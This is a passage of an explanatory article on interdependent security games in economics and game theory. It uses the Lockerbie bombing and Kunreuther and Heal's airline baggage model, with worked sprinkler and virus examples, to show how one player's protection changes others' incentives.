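# Interdependent security games: how one player's protection against infection changes everyone else's incentives

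## What an interdependent security game is

An interdependent security game is a model from game theory and economics in which people or organisations, called players, each decide how much to spend on protecting themselves. Each player's safety also depends on how much the others spend. The danger may be an infection, a fire, a computer break-in or a bomb in a suitcase. The model is a game because players must guess what the others will do to work out how much protection is worth buying. Economists and computer scientists use it to explain why a group can end up badly protected even though every member behaves sensibly. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gave the problem its name, and its first example was airlines that pass luggage to one another.

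### The bomb on Pan Am 103

On 21 December 1988 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am flight 103, bound from London to New York, over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. It killed all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. In the High Court of Justiciary's *Her Majesty's Advocate v Abdelbaset Ali Mohmed Al Megrahi* (2001), three Scottish judges found that the suitcase left Malta unaccompanied on an Air Malta flight, was transferred at Frankfurt to a Pan Am feeder flight, and was transferred again at London Heathrow to flight 103.

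In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) wrote that Malta had minimal security, that nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or London, and that staff at each airport assumed somebody had inspected it at the start. The trial evidence was less clear-cut. At Frankfurt, Pan Am X-rayed bags that arrived from other airlines, so the suitcase was X-rayed there if the judges had the route right. Pan Am's staff did not check that the owner of each such bag had boarded. Head office in New York had ruled that once they had X-rayed the bags, the aircraft should leave regardless. At Heathrow, loaders took the bags off the feeder flight straight to flight 103. Malta had what the judges called a "relatively elaborate" security system, with soldiers, explosive sniffers and a count of the bags. How the suitcase got past these checks is still unexplained, and the judges called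 this a major difficulty for the prosecution. The conviction survived a final, posthumous appeal, according to Scottish Legal News' *High Court rejects final posthumous appeal against Lockerbie bomber's conviction*. A US court will try the alleged builder of the bomb in 2027, according to Combs (2026), in *Lockerbie bombing suspect's trial to start in 2027*.

X-raying the bag was a poor substitute for opening it. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which investigated the bombing, concluded that airport X-ray machines could not reliably detect Semtex, the plastic explosive that investigators believed the bombers had used. The commission also pointed out that a US rule already in force required a physical search of any unaccompanied bag before it could fly. The operator at Frankfurt told investigators that he checked whether an electrical item looked normal,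 for example whether it had a plug. On appeal, the High Court of Justiciary again remarked on how little training such operators had received.

Pan Am could have run perfect check-in desks of its own and still carried that suitcase, because a different company had accepted it in a different country. The model describes this kind of exposure. Airlines relied on each other's security partly by design. In an earlier example, from the US case *Stanford v Kuwait Airways*, Kuwait Airways and Middle East Airlines belonged to a scheme that let passengers fly on both airlines with one ticket and one baggage check. An official of Middle East Airlines admitted knowing, in December 1984, that security at Beirut airport was minimal and that its luggage X-ray machines were not running. IATA, the airlines' trade association, had meanwhile told its members that the only solution was to create conditions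 in which they could place some reliance on other states' security.

Lockerbie fits the theory imperfectly, though. Kunreuther and Heal assume that an airline has no time to examine bags transferred from other carriers, which they say was true of every airline except Israel's El Al. But Pan Am had a check available and a rule that called for it. In 1992 a New York jury found the airline guilty of wilful misconduct that helped cause the disaster, as the United States Court of Appeals (2nd Circuit) recounted in *In re Air Disaster at Lockerbie Scotland on Dec. 21, 1988*. The case is therefore good evidence that one company's safety can depend on another's precautions, but weaker evidence for the theory's more surprising claim, that it can be rational to neglect one's own precautions because others neglect theirs.

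### The definition

*A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games* (Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan, 2014) gives the standard definition. In an interdependent security game, several "selfish but non-malicious players" choose whether to invest in security. Each wants to keep down both its spending and its own risk, which depends on the investments of some or all of the others. "Selfish" here means that a player counts only its own losses and costs, and "non-malicious" means that no player is trying to hurt another.

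In symbols, player *i* tries to make this sum as small as possible:

L × fᵢ(x) + c × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the amount of protection that player *i* buys, c is the cost per unit, and L is the loss from infection. The probability that player *i* is infected is fᵢ(x), where x is the list of all players' choices. Player *i* chooses only xᵢ, but the other players' choices also affect fᵢ. If fᵢ depended only on xᵢ, each player could decide how much protection to buy without considering the others, and this would not be a game.

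Laszka and colleagues let L and c vary from player to player. Protection can be all or nothing, such as buying antivirus software, or a matter of degree, such as how sensitive to make an intrusion alarm when higher sensitivity means more warnings for staff to check. In nearly all versions, the players know every number in the game, calculate correctly, and care only about the average outcome. Few airlines meet these assumptions, and people deciding whether to get a flu jab are even less likely to.

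Most models distinguish a direct loss, which starts with the player itself, from contagion, a loss that another player passes on. Kunreuther and Heal write p for the probability of a direct loss without protection, and q for the probability that an unprotected player passes a loss on. They also assume that disaster strikes a player only once; in their example, a second bomb on flight 103 would have done no extra damage.

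### Four ideas from game theory, with two flats and a sprinkler

Suppose two neighbours own adjoining flats. Without a sprinkler, the probability that a fire starts in a flat is p = 0.2, and an unprotected flat sends a fire through the wall with probability q = 0.1. A fire costs its victim L = 1,000. A sprinkler costs c = 210. It stops fires that start in the owner's flat but does nothing about a fire from next door. (The values of p, q and L are the ones Kunreuther and Heal use for a pair of airlines. They are far too high for real flats, but they keep the arithmetic easy.)

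Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. An owner with no sprinkler and no dangerous neighbour has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, which is also the most they would pay for a sprinkler.

A best response is a player's cheapest choice given what the others are doing. To find it, take each thing the neighbour might do and compare the two options:

| Total expected cost to one owner | Neighbour has a sprinkler | Neighbour has none |
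|---|---|---|
| Buy a sprinkler | 210 | 310 |
| Go without | 200 | 280 |

The 310 is the price of the sprinkler plus an expected loss of 100 from next door. The 280 is the owner's own 200 plus 80 from next door, which is less than 100 because a fifth of the time the flat has already burned and cannot burn again. Going without is cheaper in both columns, so it is the best response whatever the neighbour does. In many games the best response depends on what others do. For example, a person has little reason to get a perfect flu vaccine if everyone they meet has had it, but may have a strong reason if nobody has.

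A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response, so no player gains by changing its own choice alone. It need not be a good outcome for the players. Here the only equilibrium is that neither neighbour buys a sprinkler, and each bears an expected cost of 280. Both would prefer that both bought one, since each would then bear only 210, but that is not an equilibrium because either owner could save 10 by not buying. At a slightly lower price, there would be two equilibria, one in which both buy and one in which neither does.

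An externality is an effect of one player's choice on others that the player neither pays for nor is paid for. If one owner buys a sprinkler when neither has one, the buyer's cost rises from 280 to 310 and the neighbour's falls from 280 to 200. Together they are 50 better off, but the buyer is 30 worse off and the neighbour doesn't have to compensate the buyer, so neither owner buys a sprinkler.

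### How it differs from a contest with an attacker

Much of the game theory of security is about one attacker against one defender. The attacker profits from breaking in, the defender profits from preventing it, and each tries to anticipate the other. Laszka and colleagues exclude these games from their survey of interdependent security games, along with games that have many defenders whose risks are independent of one another.

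Most interdependent security games do not include the attacker as a player. They treat the threat as part of the background, so the probabilities p and q stay the same whatever the players do. The only players are the defenders, who don't want to harm each other but may still leave each other exposed. This approach suits an apartment fire better than a bomb on an aeroplane, because bombers choose their route, and Kunreuther and Heal concede that in terrorism the probabilities may shift in response to the airlines' security measures. Some later models therefore include a deliberate attacker. Attackers also depend on one another, through the underground markets that support computer crime, but Laszka and colleagues found surprisingly little work on their interdependence.

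### Where the model came from

Economists had studied parts of the problem for decades. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker analysed how people choose between insuring against a loss and making it less likely, when each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. Others studied precautions that also benefit other people. In 1998 Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt showed that LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars, benefits car owners who never bought it, because thieves cannot tell which cars have one. Such precautions resemble what economists call public goods, such as lighthouses, which help every passing ship whether or not its owner contributed. The usual worry is that people will leave others to pay for public goods.

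The closest forerunner was a January 2002 model of fire departments by Peter Orszag and Joseph Stiglitz. They pointed out that homeowners ignore the benefit of a safer house to their neighbours. According to Kunreuther and Heal, Orszag and Stiglitz had not shown that a homeowner's own incentive to take precautions weakens as the number of unprotected houses grows. The old worry was that people take less care when others are careful. Kunreuther and Heal added that precautions can become pointless when others are careless, a problem they believed nobody had examined before.

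Kunreuther and Heal came to interdependent security games through terrorism. The draft in which they first set out the case of identical players is dated 26 February 2002, five months after the September 2001 attacks. They opened the working paper that followed in April by asking whether firms have adequate incentives to invest in "anti-terrorism mechanisms". By the 2003 journal article, they had widened the question to any risk whose size depends on what others do. They later used the 2001 attacks to show that interdependence does not require physical closeness, since security failures at an airport in Boston led to the crashes at the World Trade Center in New York.

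Computer scientists came to these games through the study of public goods. Laszka and colleagues trace much of their field's modelling to a 2004 paper by the economist Hal Varian, who treated the security of a whole system as a single shared quantity and asked how individual efforts combine to produce it. In his "weakest link" version, everyone is only as safe as the least careful player, as when one poorly secured entry point lets an intruder into a company's network. In the "best shot" version, one careful player is enough, as when a file survives censorship because one computer still holds a copy. In the "total effort" version, security depends on the average effort, which suits a problem like spam, where each careless user makes things a little worse for everyone. Each version corresponds to a different choice of fᵢ in the formula.

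Researchers have since applied the model to several settings. One person's vaccination also protects the people they would have infected. A sprinkler in one flat also protects the neighbours, up to a point: the insurance agent for Heal's building estimated that a serious fire usually ruins the floor where it starts and damages two floors above and two below. An airline that screens every bag it checks in still carries bags from airlines that screen none. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a virus that enters a computer network through one unprotected machine can infect all the others. Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* adds companies at risk of bankruptcy. Barings, a British bank, collapsed because of a single trader in its Singapore branch, regardless of the care its other branches took.

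## The airline baggage game: protection that leaves a player exposed to others

Kunreuther and Heal built their model around two airlines that transfer bags to each other. Each airline decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to screen the bags that its own passengers check in. Screening costs c per trip. It catches every bomb in those bags but doesn't cover bags transferred from the other airline. An airline that suffers an explosion loses L.

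On any trip, an airline that doesn't screen has a probability p of loading a bomb that explodes on one of its own planes, and a probability q of loading one that travels on to the other airline and explodes there. One bomb can't do both, so p + q is at most 1. An airline that screens never passes on a bomb.

In their April 2002 working paper, Kunreuther and Heal defined q as the chance that a dangerous bag moves on to another airline once the first airline has accepted it. Under that definition, the danger to the second airline would be p × q, because the first airline has to accept the bomb before passing it on. But the payoffs in both versions of the paper use q alone, which is correct only under the December 2002 manuscript's definition, given above.

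### What each airline pays

Every combination of choices gives an airline an expected cost:

| Expected cost to one airline | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | c | c + qL |
| Doesn't screen | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

Three of these are straightforward. If both airlines screen, each pays the screening cost c and has no expected loss. If only one screens, it pays c and still bears the expected loss qL from its partner's bags, while the partner saves c and bears only pL, the expected loss from its own bags.

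When neither airline screens, the formula multiplies the expected loss from the partner's bags by (1 − p) for the same reason as with the two flats: a plane that the airline's own bags have destroyed can't be destroyed again. You can also find the plane's total chance of destruction by subtracting its chance of escaping both bombs, (1 − p)(1 − q), from 1. This requires the two dangers to be statistically independent, an assumption Kearns and Ortiz state explicitly in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*.

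The strategic part of the theory depends on this small correction. In a more general model, Kunreuther and Heal added a parameter α that measures how far losses fail to add up. At α = 1 a second disaster adds no loss, and at α = 0 it adds as much as it would have caused alone. If the other airline doesn't screen, screening is worth pL − αpqL. At α = 0 this becomes pL, the same as when the other airline does screen. The other airline's failure to screen would then still cost the airline qL, but it wouldn't affect whether the airline should screen its own bags.

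### The two thresholds

To find its best response, an airline compares the two rows of the table. If the other airline screens, screening costs c and going without costs pL, so it screens when

c < pL

If the other airline doesn't screen, the condition is c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL. Taking qL from both sides leaves

c < pL − pqL = pL(1 − q)

These thresholds are the most the airline will pay for screening, given what the other airline does. Since 1 − q is less than 1, the threshold is lower when the other airline does not screen. An airline with no partner could eliminate its bomb risk by paying c. With a partner that does not screen, paying c sometimes keeps the airline's own bag from destroying a plane that the partner's bag destroys anyway. The difference between the thresholds, pqL, is the expected loss in these cases, which screening does not prevent.

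### Four ranges of cost

With the numbers from the two flats (p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000), the thresholds are 180 and 200, and each airline bears 280 if neither screens. The outcome then depends on the price of screening:

| Cost of screening | Equilibrium | Cheapest outcome for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both screen | Both screen |
| 180 to 200 | Both screen, or neither does | Both screen |
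| 200 to 280 | Neither screens | Both screen |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | Neither screens |

If screening costs less than 180, it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other airline does. Neither airline has to guess what the other will do, so there is no coordination problem.

Between 180 and 200 they do have to guess. At c = 185, the expected costs to the two airlines, with A's first, are:

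| | B screens | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| A doesn't | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If B screens, A pays 185 if it screens and 200 if it doesn't. If B doesn't screen, A pays 285 if it screens and 280 if it doesn't. Each airline therefore wants to match the other, and both screening and neither screening are Nash equilibria. Economists call this a coordination problem because each airline pays 95 less when both screen, but neither can reach that equilibrium alone. Kunreuther and Heal describe the solution as indeterminate.

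What an airline does in this range depends on how likely it thinks the other is to screen. At c = 185 a mistaken decision to screen costs only 5, while a mistaken decision not to costs 15, so screening is worth it if the other airline will screen with a probability above one in four. At c = 195 the stakes reverse and the probability has to exceed three in four. Two airlines could thus have the same technology, face the same danger and both understand the game perfectly, yet end up unprotected because each doubted the other. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each airline screens at random with exactly the probability that leaves the other indifferent. It is fragile, since any small change in expectations sends both airlines to one extreme or the other, and Kunreuther and Heal count only the two stable equilibria.)

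The game is a prisoner's dilemma when screening costs between 200 and 280. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would get shorter sentences if both kept quiet. Likewise, each airline does better by not screening whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both screened. The neighbours who could buy a sprinkler for 210 were in the same position. If one airline promised to screen at that price, the other still wouldn't, because going without screening would then cost it only 200. At 185, if one airline promised to screen and the other believed it, the other would want to screen too, so the two situations need different remedies.

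If the screening cost c is above 280, screening costs each airline more than the whole risk it removes. If only one airline screens, it bears c + 100 and its partner bears 200, for a total of c + 300. The total is 560 if neither screens, so a single screener lowers it only if c is below 260. A second screener lowers the total by a further 300 − c. When c is between 260 and 280, then, screening by one airline raises the total, but screening by both lowers it. Above 280, either arrangement costs the pair more than not screening, so the airlines are right not to screen.

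The April and December 2002 versions of the paper misprint the most important boundary, the one between the dilemma and the coordination problem. They give the condition for two equilibria as pL < c < pL(1 − q), which no value of c can satisfy. Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* gives it correctly as pL(1 − q) < c < pL.

The April version also used different numbers, p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, so an airline faced more risk from its partner's bags than from its own. The thresholds are then 80 and 100, and the cost when neither screens is again 280. The range with two equilibria is still 20 wide, but the prisoner's dilemma now covers screening costs from 100 to 280. Raising the share of the risk that comes from others mostly widens the range of the dilemma.

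### More than two airlines

Suppose there are n airlines and bags change airlines at most once. A transferred bomb is equally likely to go to any of the other n − 1 airlines, so each unscreened airline sends one to a given other airline with probability q/(n − 1).

Suppose there are three airlines, q = 0.1, and only one airline screens. That airline can receive a bomb from the first of the other two with probability 0.05 and, if it doesn't, from the second with the same probability. Its expected loss from contagion is (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) × 1,000 = 97.5. This falls to 50 if one of the others also screens, and to zero if both do.

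Kunreuther and Heal write X(n, 0) for the expected loss from contagion when there are n airlines and none of the others screens. The airline escapes every partner's bomb with probability [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n−1), so

X(n, 0) = {1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n−1)} L

This takes the place of qL in the two-airline payoffs, and the same subtraction as before gives the condition for screening when nobody else does:

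c < p[L − X(n, 0)]

With ten airlines, X(10, 0) is about 95.7 and the threshold is 180.9. (The manuscript gives the correct threshold but prints X(10, 0) as 19.1, which is p times X(10, 0).) As the number of airlines n grows, X(n, 0) approaches (1 − e^(−q))L. In the example this limit is 95.2, close to the 100 that a single careless partner causes.

The slight fall occurs because an airline with many partners occasionally receives two transferred bombs, and the second does no extra harm. An airline with one partner can receive only one. The average number of bombs that reach an airline is q however many airlines there are, so the same average destroys slightly fewer planes when there are more airlines. Kunreuther and Heal instead explain the fall by saying that a dangerous bag is less likely to reach any particular airline when there are more of them. That is true of each bag, but more airlines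 are also sending bags, and the two changes cancel exactly.

The formula (1 − e^(−q))L is largest at q = 1, where it equals 0.63L. Contagion then takes away 63% of the benefit of screening, and 37% remains. Heal and Kunreuther mistakenly write that when bags are very likely to change airlines, the benefit approaches 63% of what it would be without contagion. Their *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, an appendix to a review of the US government's bioterrorism risk assessment, repeats the figure. The remaining share can't fall all the way to 37%, because p + q can't exceed 1 and an airline with q = 1 would have no bombs of its own to catch. With p = 0.2, q can be at most 0.8, and screening then keeps about 45% of its value when there are very many airlines.

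### A virus that can reach every machine

Kunreuther and Heal then replaced the airlines with computers on a shared network. Each owner can buy protection against attacks from outside, but this protection doesn't stop a virus that comes from another machine on the network, which the computer treats as a friendly source. An unprotected machine lets a virus in and can pass it to every other machine, reaching each one with probability q. A protected machine therefore escapes only if each of the other n − 1 machines fails to infect it, and the expected loss from contagion becomes

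X(n, 0) = [1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)] L

With two players this is qL, the same as for baggage. After that the two cases part company, as the example numbers show:

| Number of players | Contagion loss, baggage | Threshold, baggage | Contagion loss, virus | Threshold, virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 180 | 100 | 180 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 180.5 | 190 | 162 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 180.9 | 612.6 | 77.5 |
| 50 | 95.3 | 180.9 | 994.3 | 1.1 |
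| No limit | 95.2 | 181.0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The limits differ because a bomb explodes only once, whereas a virus that has infected one computer can just as easily infect the next. Heal and Kunreuther compare the airlines to children playing pass the parcel, since only one of them has the bomb when it explodes. Adding an airline adds a possible source of bombs, but also another place for each bomb to go. Adding a computer only adds a source of infection. The average number of infections sent to a protected machine is therefore q × (n − 1), which grows with the network until infection is practically certain. Protection against outside attacks is then worthless, because the machine will be infected anyway.

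Kunreuther and Heal concluded that protecting a computer can never be a dominant strategy if it costs anything. Strictly, this holds only in the limit, as the number of machines grows. On a network of ten machines, an owner should buy protection at a price of 50 even if the other nine have none, because the threshold is 77.5. The conclusion also concerns only the worst case, in which no one else is protected. If everyone else is protected, protection is worth pL = 200 on a network of any size. A larger network therefore keeps the equilibrium in which everyone buys protection, but it widens the range of prices at which there is also an equilibrium in which no one does, from 180–200 with two machines to 1.1–200 with fifty.

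Fire in a block of flats falls between the two because it can spread to several homes, but only to those nearby. The exponent in the virus formula therefore becomes m, the number of nearby flats a fire can reach. If each floor has one flat and fire can spread two floors up and two down, as the insurance agent estimates, m is 4. A sprinkler is then worth 200 × 0.9⁴, or about 131, to an owner whose neighbours have none, whether the building has ten storeys or fifty.

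### How much discouragement there is

The example's values of p and q are much too high for a danger like a bomb on an aeroplane, and the size of the result depends on them. Suppose instead that p and q are each one in a million per trip and that an explosion costs $1 billion. Screening is then worth $1,000 a trip to an airline if the other airline screens, and $999.999 if it doesn't. There are two equilibria only if the price of screening falls within that range of a tenth of a cent, while the game is a prisoner's dilemma at prices from $1,000 to almost $2,000.

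With realistic numbers for baggage, the old problem remains: airlines ignore the harm they do to each other. The new problem, that one airline's carelessness discourages precautions by another, almost disappears. That discouragement arises only because an airline's screening may stop a bomb on a plane that another airline's bag would destroy anyway. Kunreuther and Heal defend the assumption that disaster strikes only once by saying that the probabilities are so low that single occurrences are all one can reasonably consider. But if double disasters are that rare, planes that would be destroyed despite an airline's own successful screening are just as rare.

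Kearns and Ortiz ran into the same problem when they simulated the game with 122 real airlines. They set p at 0.01, remarked that this was "(hopefully)" far too large, and argued that only the relationship between the parameters matters, which isn't true of the discouragement effect. They set the cost of screening at 0.9% of the loss from an explosion, so an airline gives up screening only if there is more than a 10% chance that its partners' bags would destroy one of its planes.

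The theory fits computer networks better, because a large number of machines can make up for a small q, the chance that one infects another. If each of 5,000 machines has a one in a thousand chance of infecting any other, protection against outside attacks is worth less than 1% as much to an owner whose neighbours have none as to an owner whose neighbours all have it.

### Why identical players all choose alike

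The two-airline game has no equilibrium in which one airline screens and the other does not. For one to skip screening, c would have to be above pL, and for the other to screen, c would have to be below pL(1 − q), which is smaller than pL. Kunreuther and Heal prove that games with any number of identical players also have no equilibrium in which some players invest in protection and others do not.

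The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some equilibrium, some players protect themselves and others don't. An unprotected player then has one more protected player around it than a protected player does, because a protected player doesn't count itself. The unprotected player's surroundings are safer, so its cost threshold is higher. If the price is low enough to make protection worthwhile for the protected player, it must also be low enough for the unprotected one. The unprotected player therefore isn't making a best response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

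With three airlines, an airline's threshold price for screening is 180.5 if neither of the others screens, 190 if one does and 200 if both do. For two airlines to screen while the third doesn't, the price would have to be at most 190 for the two and at least 200 for the third, which is impossible if all three face the same price. The same reasoning shows that players who choose at random must all use the same probability in equilibrium.

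Real neighbours don't all make the same choice. Kearns and Ortiz point to large apartment buildings where some owners have sprinklers and others don't, and they looked for equilibria in which players choose differently. One explanation is that the players differ. In the two-airline example, if screening costs one airline 205 and the other 175, the first never screens and the second always does. This requires one cost to be above both thresholds and the other below both, so the costs must differ by at least pqL, which is 20 here. When the probabilities are small, a tiny difference in cost is enough, so a mixture of careful and careless airlines is much easier to explain than it might seem from the proof for identical players.

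### What the game assumes

In the model, an airline either screens bags or doesn't, and screening catches everything. Kearns and Ortiz say that allowing for imperfect screening has no qualitative effect, but other simplifications have more influence on the results.

The baggage game assumes that a player's protection is only partial. Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012), in *Interdependent Defense Games*, call the players of the original game "fully transfer-vulnerable" because investing does nothing about dangers that come from others. They point out that vaccines and computer security often block at least some of those dangers. An airline like El Al, which also screens the bags it receives from other airlines, has complete protection, so its incentive to invest falls as others invest, whereas in the original game it rises.

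In the game, a danger also moves only once, from the player where it starts to another player. Laszka and colleagues therefore class the game separately from epidemic models, in which an infection spreads from neighbour to neighbour. A single transfer describes a computer worm poorly, but it is enough for Lockerbie because, on the judges' account, the suitcase changed airlines only once, though it changed planes twice.

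The players are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average cost. To a risk-neutral airline, a one in a million chance of losing $1 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $1,000. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a remark in the April 2002 paper that a single act of terrorism was enough to bring down Pan American as a company. An airline that fears for its survival would pay more for screening than the thresholds imply.

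The game lasts a single period, so airlines cannot respond to what their partners do or build a reputation for care. It also treats protection as a cost per trip, although an airline would buy the machines once and use them for years. In their later appendix, Heal and Kunreuther note that a real airline would have to weigh the purchase price against discounted benefits over the life of the equipment. They also cite field and laboratory evidence that many people decline to buy protection because they are short-sighted or short of money, and the game includes neither factor.

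Finally, the players in the game know p, q, L and c. Chan and colleagues call the likelihood of deliberate attacks notoriously difficult to estimate, because attacks are so rare. Kearns and Ortiz learned a good deal from 35,362 actual flight reservations about how passengers, and presumably their bags, moved between airlines. But they couldn't estimate p or the cost of screening from the reservations, so they had to choose values for both.

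## Why others' protection can raise or lower a player's own incentive

In the baggage game, an airline will pay up to 200 for screening if its partner screens, but only up to 180 if its partner doesn't. If protection also stops contagion, it is worth more to a player whose neighbour is unprotected. Players' choices are strategic complements if each player's cost threshold rises as more of the others protect themselves, and strategic substitutes if it falls. The terms come from a 1985 paper by Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer on competing firms.

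### The general threshold

Kunreuther and Heal built a model in 2004 that covers both cases. In it, a player's exposure depends on K, the group of other players who have invested. Let X(K) be the expected loss from contagion to an unprotected player, and Y(K) the expected loss from contagion that remains after buying protection. If disaster strikes only once, an unprotected player bears pL + (1 − p)X(K), and a protected one bears c + Y(K). The threshold is the cost at which the two are equal:

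c(K) = pL + (1 − p)X(K) − Y(K)

Partial protection doesn't shield a player from contagion, so Y(K) equals X(K) and the threshold becomes p[L − X(K)]. As more players invest, X(K) falls and the threshold rises. Besides airlines and flats, Kunreuther and Heal give the example of electricity companies, since a failure elsewhere in the grid can cut off a company that has taken every precaution.

Complete protection also removes a player's own risk of contagion, so Y(K) is zero and the threshold is pL + (1 − p)X(K). The threshold falls as more players invest, because there is less contagion left to avoid. Examples are a perfect vaccine and a company division that separates legally from the rest so that neither's failure can harm the other. As more divisions separate, the remaining ones have less reason to do so.

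The model also covers investments that aim at a gain, such as research. Let p be the chance that a firm's research succeeds, G the value of a discovery, and B(K) the expected value of what the firm will learn free from the firms in K. The threshold is p[G − B(K)]. This has the same form as the threshold for partial protection, but other firms' research lowers it by increasing B(K), whereas other airlines' screening raises the threshold for protection by reducing X(K). If p = 0.2 and G = 1,000, a firm will pay up to 200 for research when its rival does none, and up to 160 when its rival does some and any discovery leaks out.

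Kunreuther and Heal print the research formula with its two terms swapped, and Laszka and colleagues copy it, but the payoffs in the original paper give the version above. Both papers also label this class "positive externalities", which is confusing because screening and vaccination benefit other people too.

### Complete protection with the same numbers

Suppose the two neighbours with p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000 can buy a device that stops fires from next door as well as their own. A protected owner pays c and expects no fire losses. An unprotected owner expects to lose 200 if the neighbour is protected and 280 if not, so buying the device is worthwhile when c is below 200 in the first case and below 280 in the second.

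| Cost of protection | Equilibrium | Cheapest outcome for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | Both protect | Both protect |
| 200 to 280 | Exactly one protects | One protects |
| 280 to 360 | Neither protects | One protects |
| Above 360 | Neither protects | Neither protects |

When the device costs 240, one owner buys it and the other free-rides, going without because the neighbour's protection has already lowered the risk. The buyer bears 240 and the free-rider 200. This may be unfair, but it isn't wasteful, because the pair's total is 440 and a second device would raise it to 480.

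Kunreuther and Heal reach the opposite conclusion in their vaccination version of this example. They argue that forcing the second person to be vaccinated would lower the total. But their total includes the unvaccinated person's risk of catching the disease from the vaccinated one, which their own model rules out.

When protection costs 300, neither owner buys it. A single buyer would pay 300 to avoid an expected loss of 280, but the purchase would also save the neighbour 80, so the pair would be 60 better off. This is underinvestment without free-riding, because neither owner has protection that the other could benefit from.

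The two problems can occur together once there are three owners, each of whom can set fire to both of the others. An owner would then pay up to 352 for protection if neither of the others has it, 280 if one does and 200 if both do. At a cost of 300, only one owner buys. Each of the other two would have bought if nobody else had, but doesn't once one owner is protected. The group's total cost is 860, compared with 800 if two owners had bought.

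### Is there only one equilibrium?

Games with complete protection can have more than one Nash equilibrium, although Kunreuther and Heal state that they have only one. Their own two-person example has two, since either person may be the one who gets the vaccine, and one region of their diagram for the research game is labeled "Both I,N & N,I". Their claim is right about how many identical players invest but leaves open which ones do. If three identical owners face a cost of 240, two will buy, and any of the three may be the free-rider. In another equilibrium, players choose at random. With two owners and a cost of 240, each buys with probability one half, so neither has protection a quarter of the time.

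If the players differ, it matters who invests. Suppose the device costs one of two owners 210 and the other 270. Both costs lie between 200 and 280, so either owner could be the lone buyer in equilibrium. The total cost is 410 if the first buys and 470 if the second does.

With substitutes, there may be no equilibrium in which every player makes a definite choice. Chan and Ortiz, in *Computing Nash Equilibria in Generalized Interdependent Security Games*, show this for players arranged in a ring in which danger travels one way. Suppose three owners form such a ring, so that A can catch fire only from C, B only from A, and C only from B, and the device costs 240. If A buys, B has no need to, so C buys, and then A has no need to buy. If A doesn't buy, B does, so C doesn't, and then A should buy. In the only equilibrium, the owners choose at random.

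Kunreuther and Heal thought they had proved that there is always an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. Their proof starts with everyone investing and, in each round, switches all the players who would do better not investing. It assumes that investing is most attractive when everyone else has invested, which is true for baggage screening but false for a vaccine.

### How much contagion must protection block?

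Most real protection lies between the two extremes. Suppose it stops all direct losses and a fraction e of the contagion that would otherwise get through, and that protected players still pass nothing on. Then Y(K) = (1 − e)X(K), and the threshold becomes

c(K) = pL + (e − p)X(K)

For two players, the threshold is pL + qL(e − p) beside an unprotected neighbour and pL beside a protected one. If e is less than p, an unprotected neighbour lowers the threshold, so the players' choices are complements. If e is greater than p, an unprotected neighbour raises the threshold, so their choices are substitutes. Chan and Ortiz give the same condition in terms of the share of contagion that protection lets through.

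| Share of contagion blocked (e) | Threshold, unprotected neighbour | Threshold, protected neighbour | Choices are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 200 | Complements |
| 0.1 | 190 | 200 | Complements |
| 0.2 | 200 | 200 | Independent |
| 0.5 | 230 | 200 | Substitutes |
| 1 | 280 | 200 | Substitutes |

The switch comes at e = p because a careless neighbour has two opposite effects on the benefit of protecting yourself. The neighbour may destroy what you protected from your own accidents, which reduces the benefit by pqL. But your protection can also stop some of the neighbour's contagion, which adds eqL. The first effect exists only because a second disaster adds no further loss. If it did as much damage as the first, protection that stopped any contagion would make the players' choices substitutes.

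When p is one in a million, choices are complements only if protection blocks less than a millionth of the contagion. In the earlier example, with p and q of one in a million and a loss of $1 billion, a careless partner lowered an airline's threshold by a tenth of a cent. If the airline's screening also caught one transferred bomb in a hundred, a careless partner would raise the threshold by about $10, ten thousand times as much. So for a single rare danger that can pass between two players, even slight protection against contagion reverses Kunreuther and Heal's finding that a careless partner discourages investment.

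The same game can include both kinds of player. Chan and Ortiz call those with complements "followers" and those with substitutes "free riders". They simulated the game on the friendship network of a 34-member karate club, setting the share of contagion that got past each member's protection to a random value around 0.4. When protection was expensive, about three-quarters of the members were free riders. Every follower invested, but only a fifth of the free riders did.

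### Free-riding and discouragement

A free-rider goes without protection because its risk is already low, while a discouraged player does so because its risk is high and protection would remove too little of it. Both leave a group with less protection than would be best for it, and someone who sees only that few flats in a building have sprinklers can't tell whether the rest are free-riding or discouraged.

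The difference shows when a neighbour buys protection. A discouraged owner becomes more willing to buy, and a free-rider less willing. If a city gave sprinklers to a few owners, other owners might therefore follow or drop out, depending on whether the sprinklers also stopped fires from next door. (The first possibility is the basis of tipping, which a later section covers.)

Owners can underinvest without either motive. When e = 0.2 in the table, an owner will pay up to 200 for a device whatever the neighbour does. If a device costs 210, neither owner buys one, because each ignores the benefit to the other. The pair would bear a total cost of 420 with two devices, compared with 560 with none.

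### Strong and weak protection on a network

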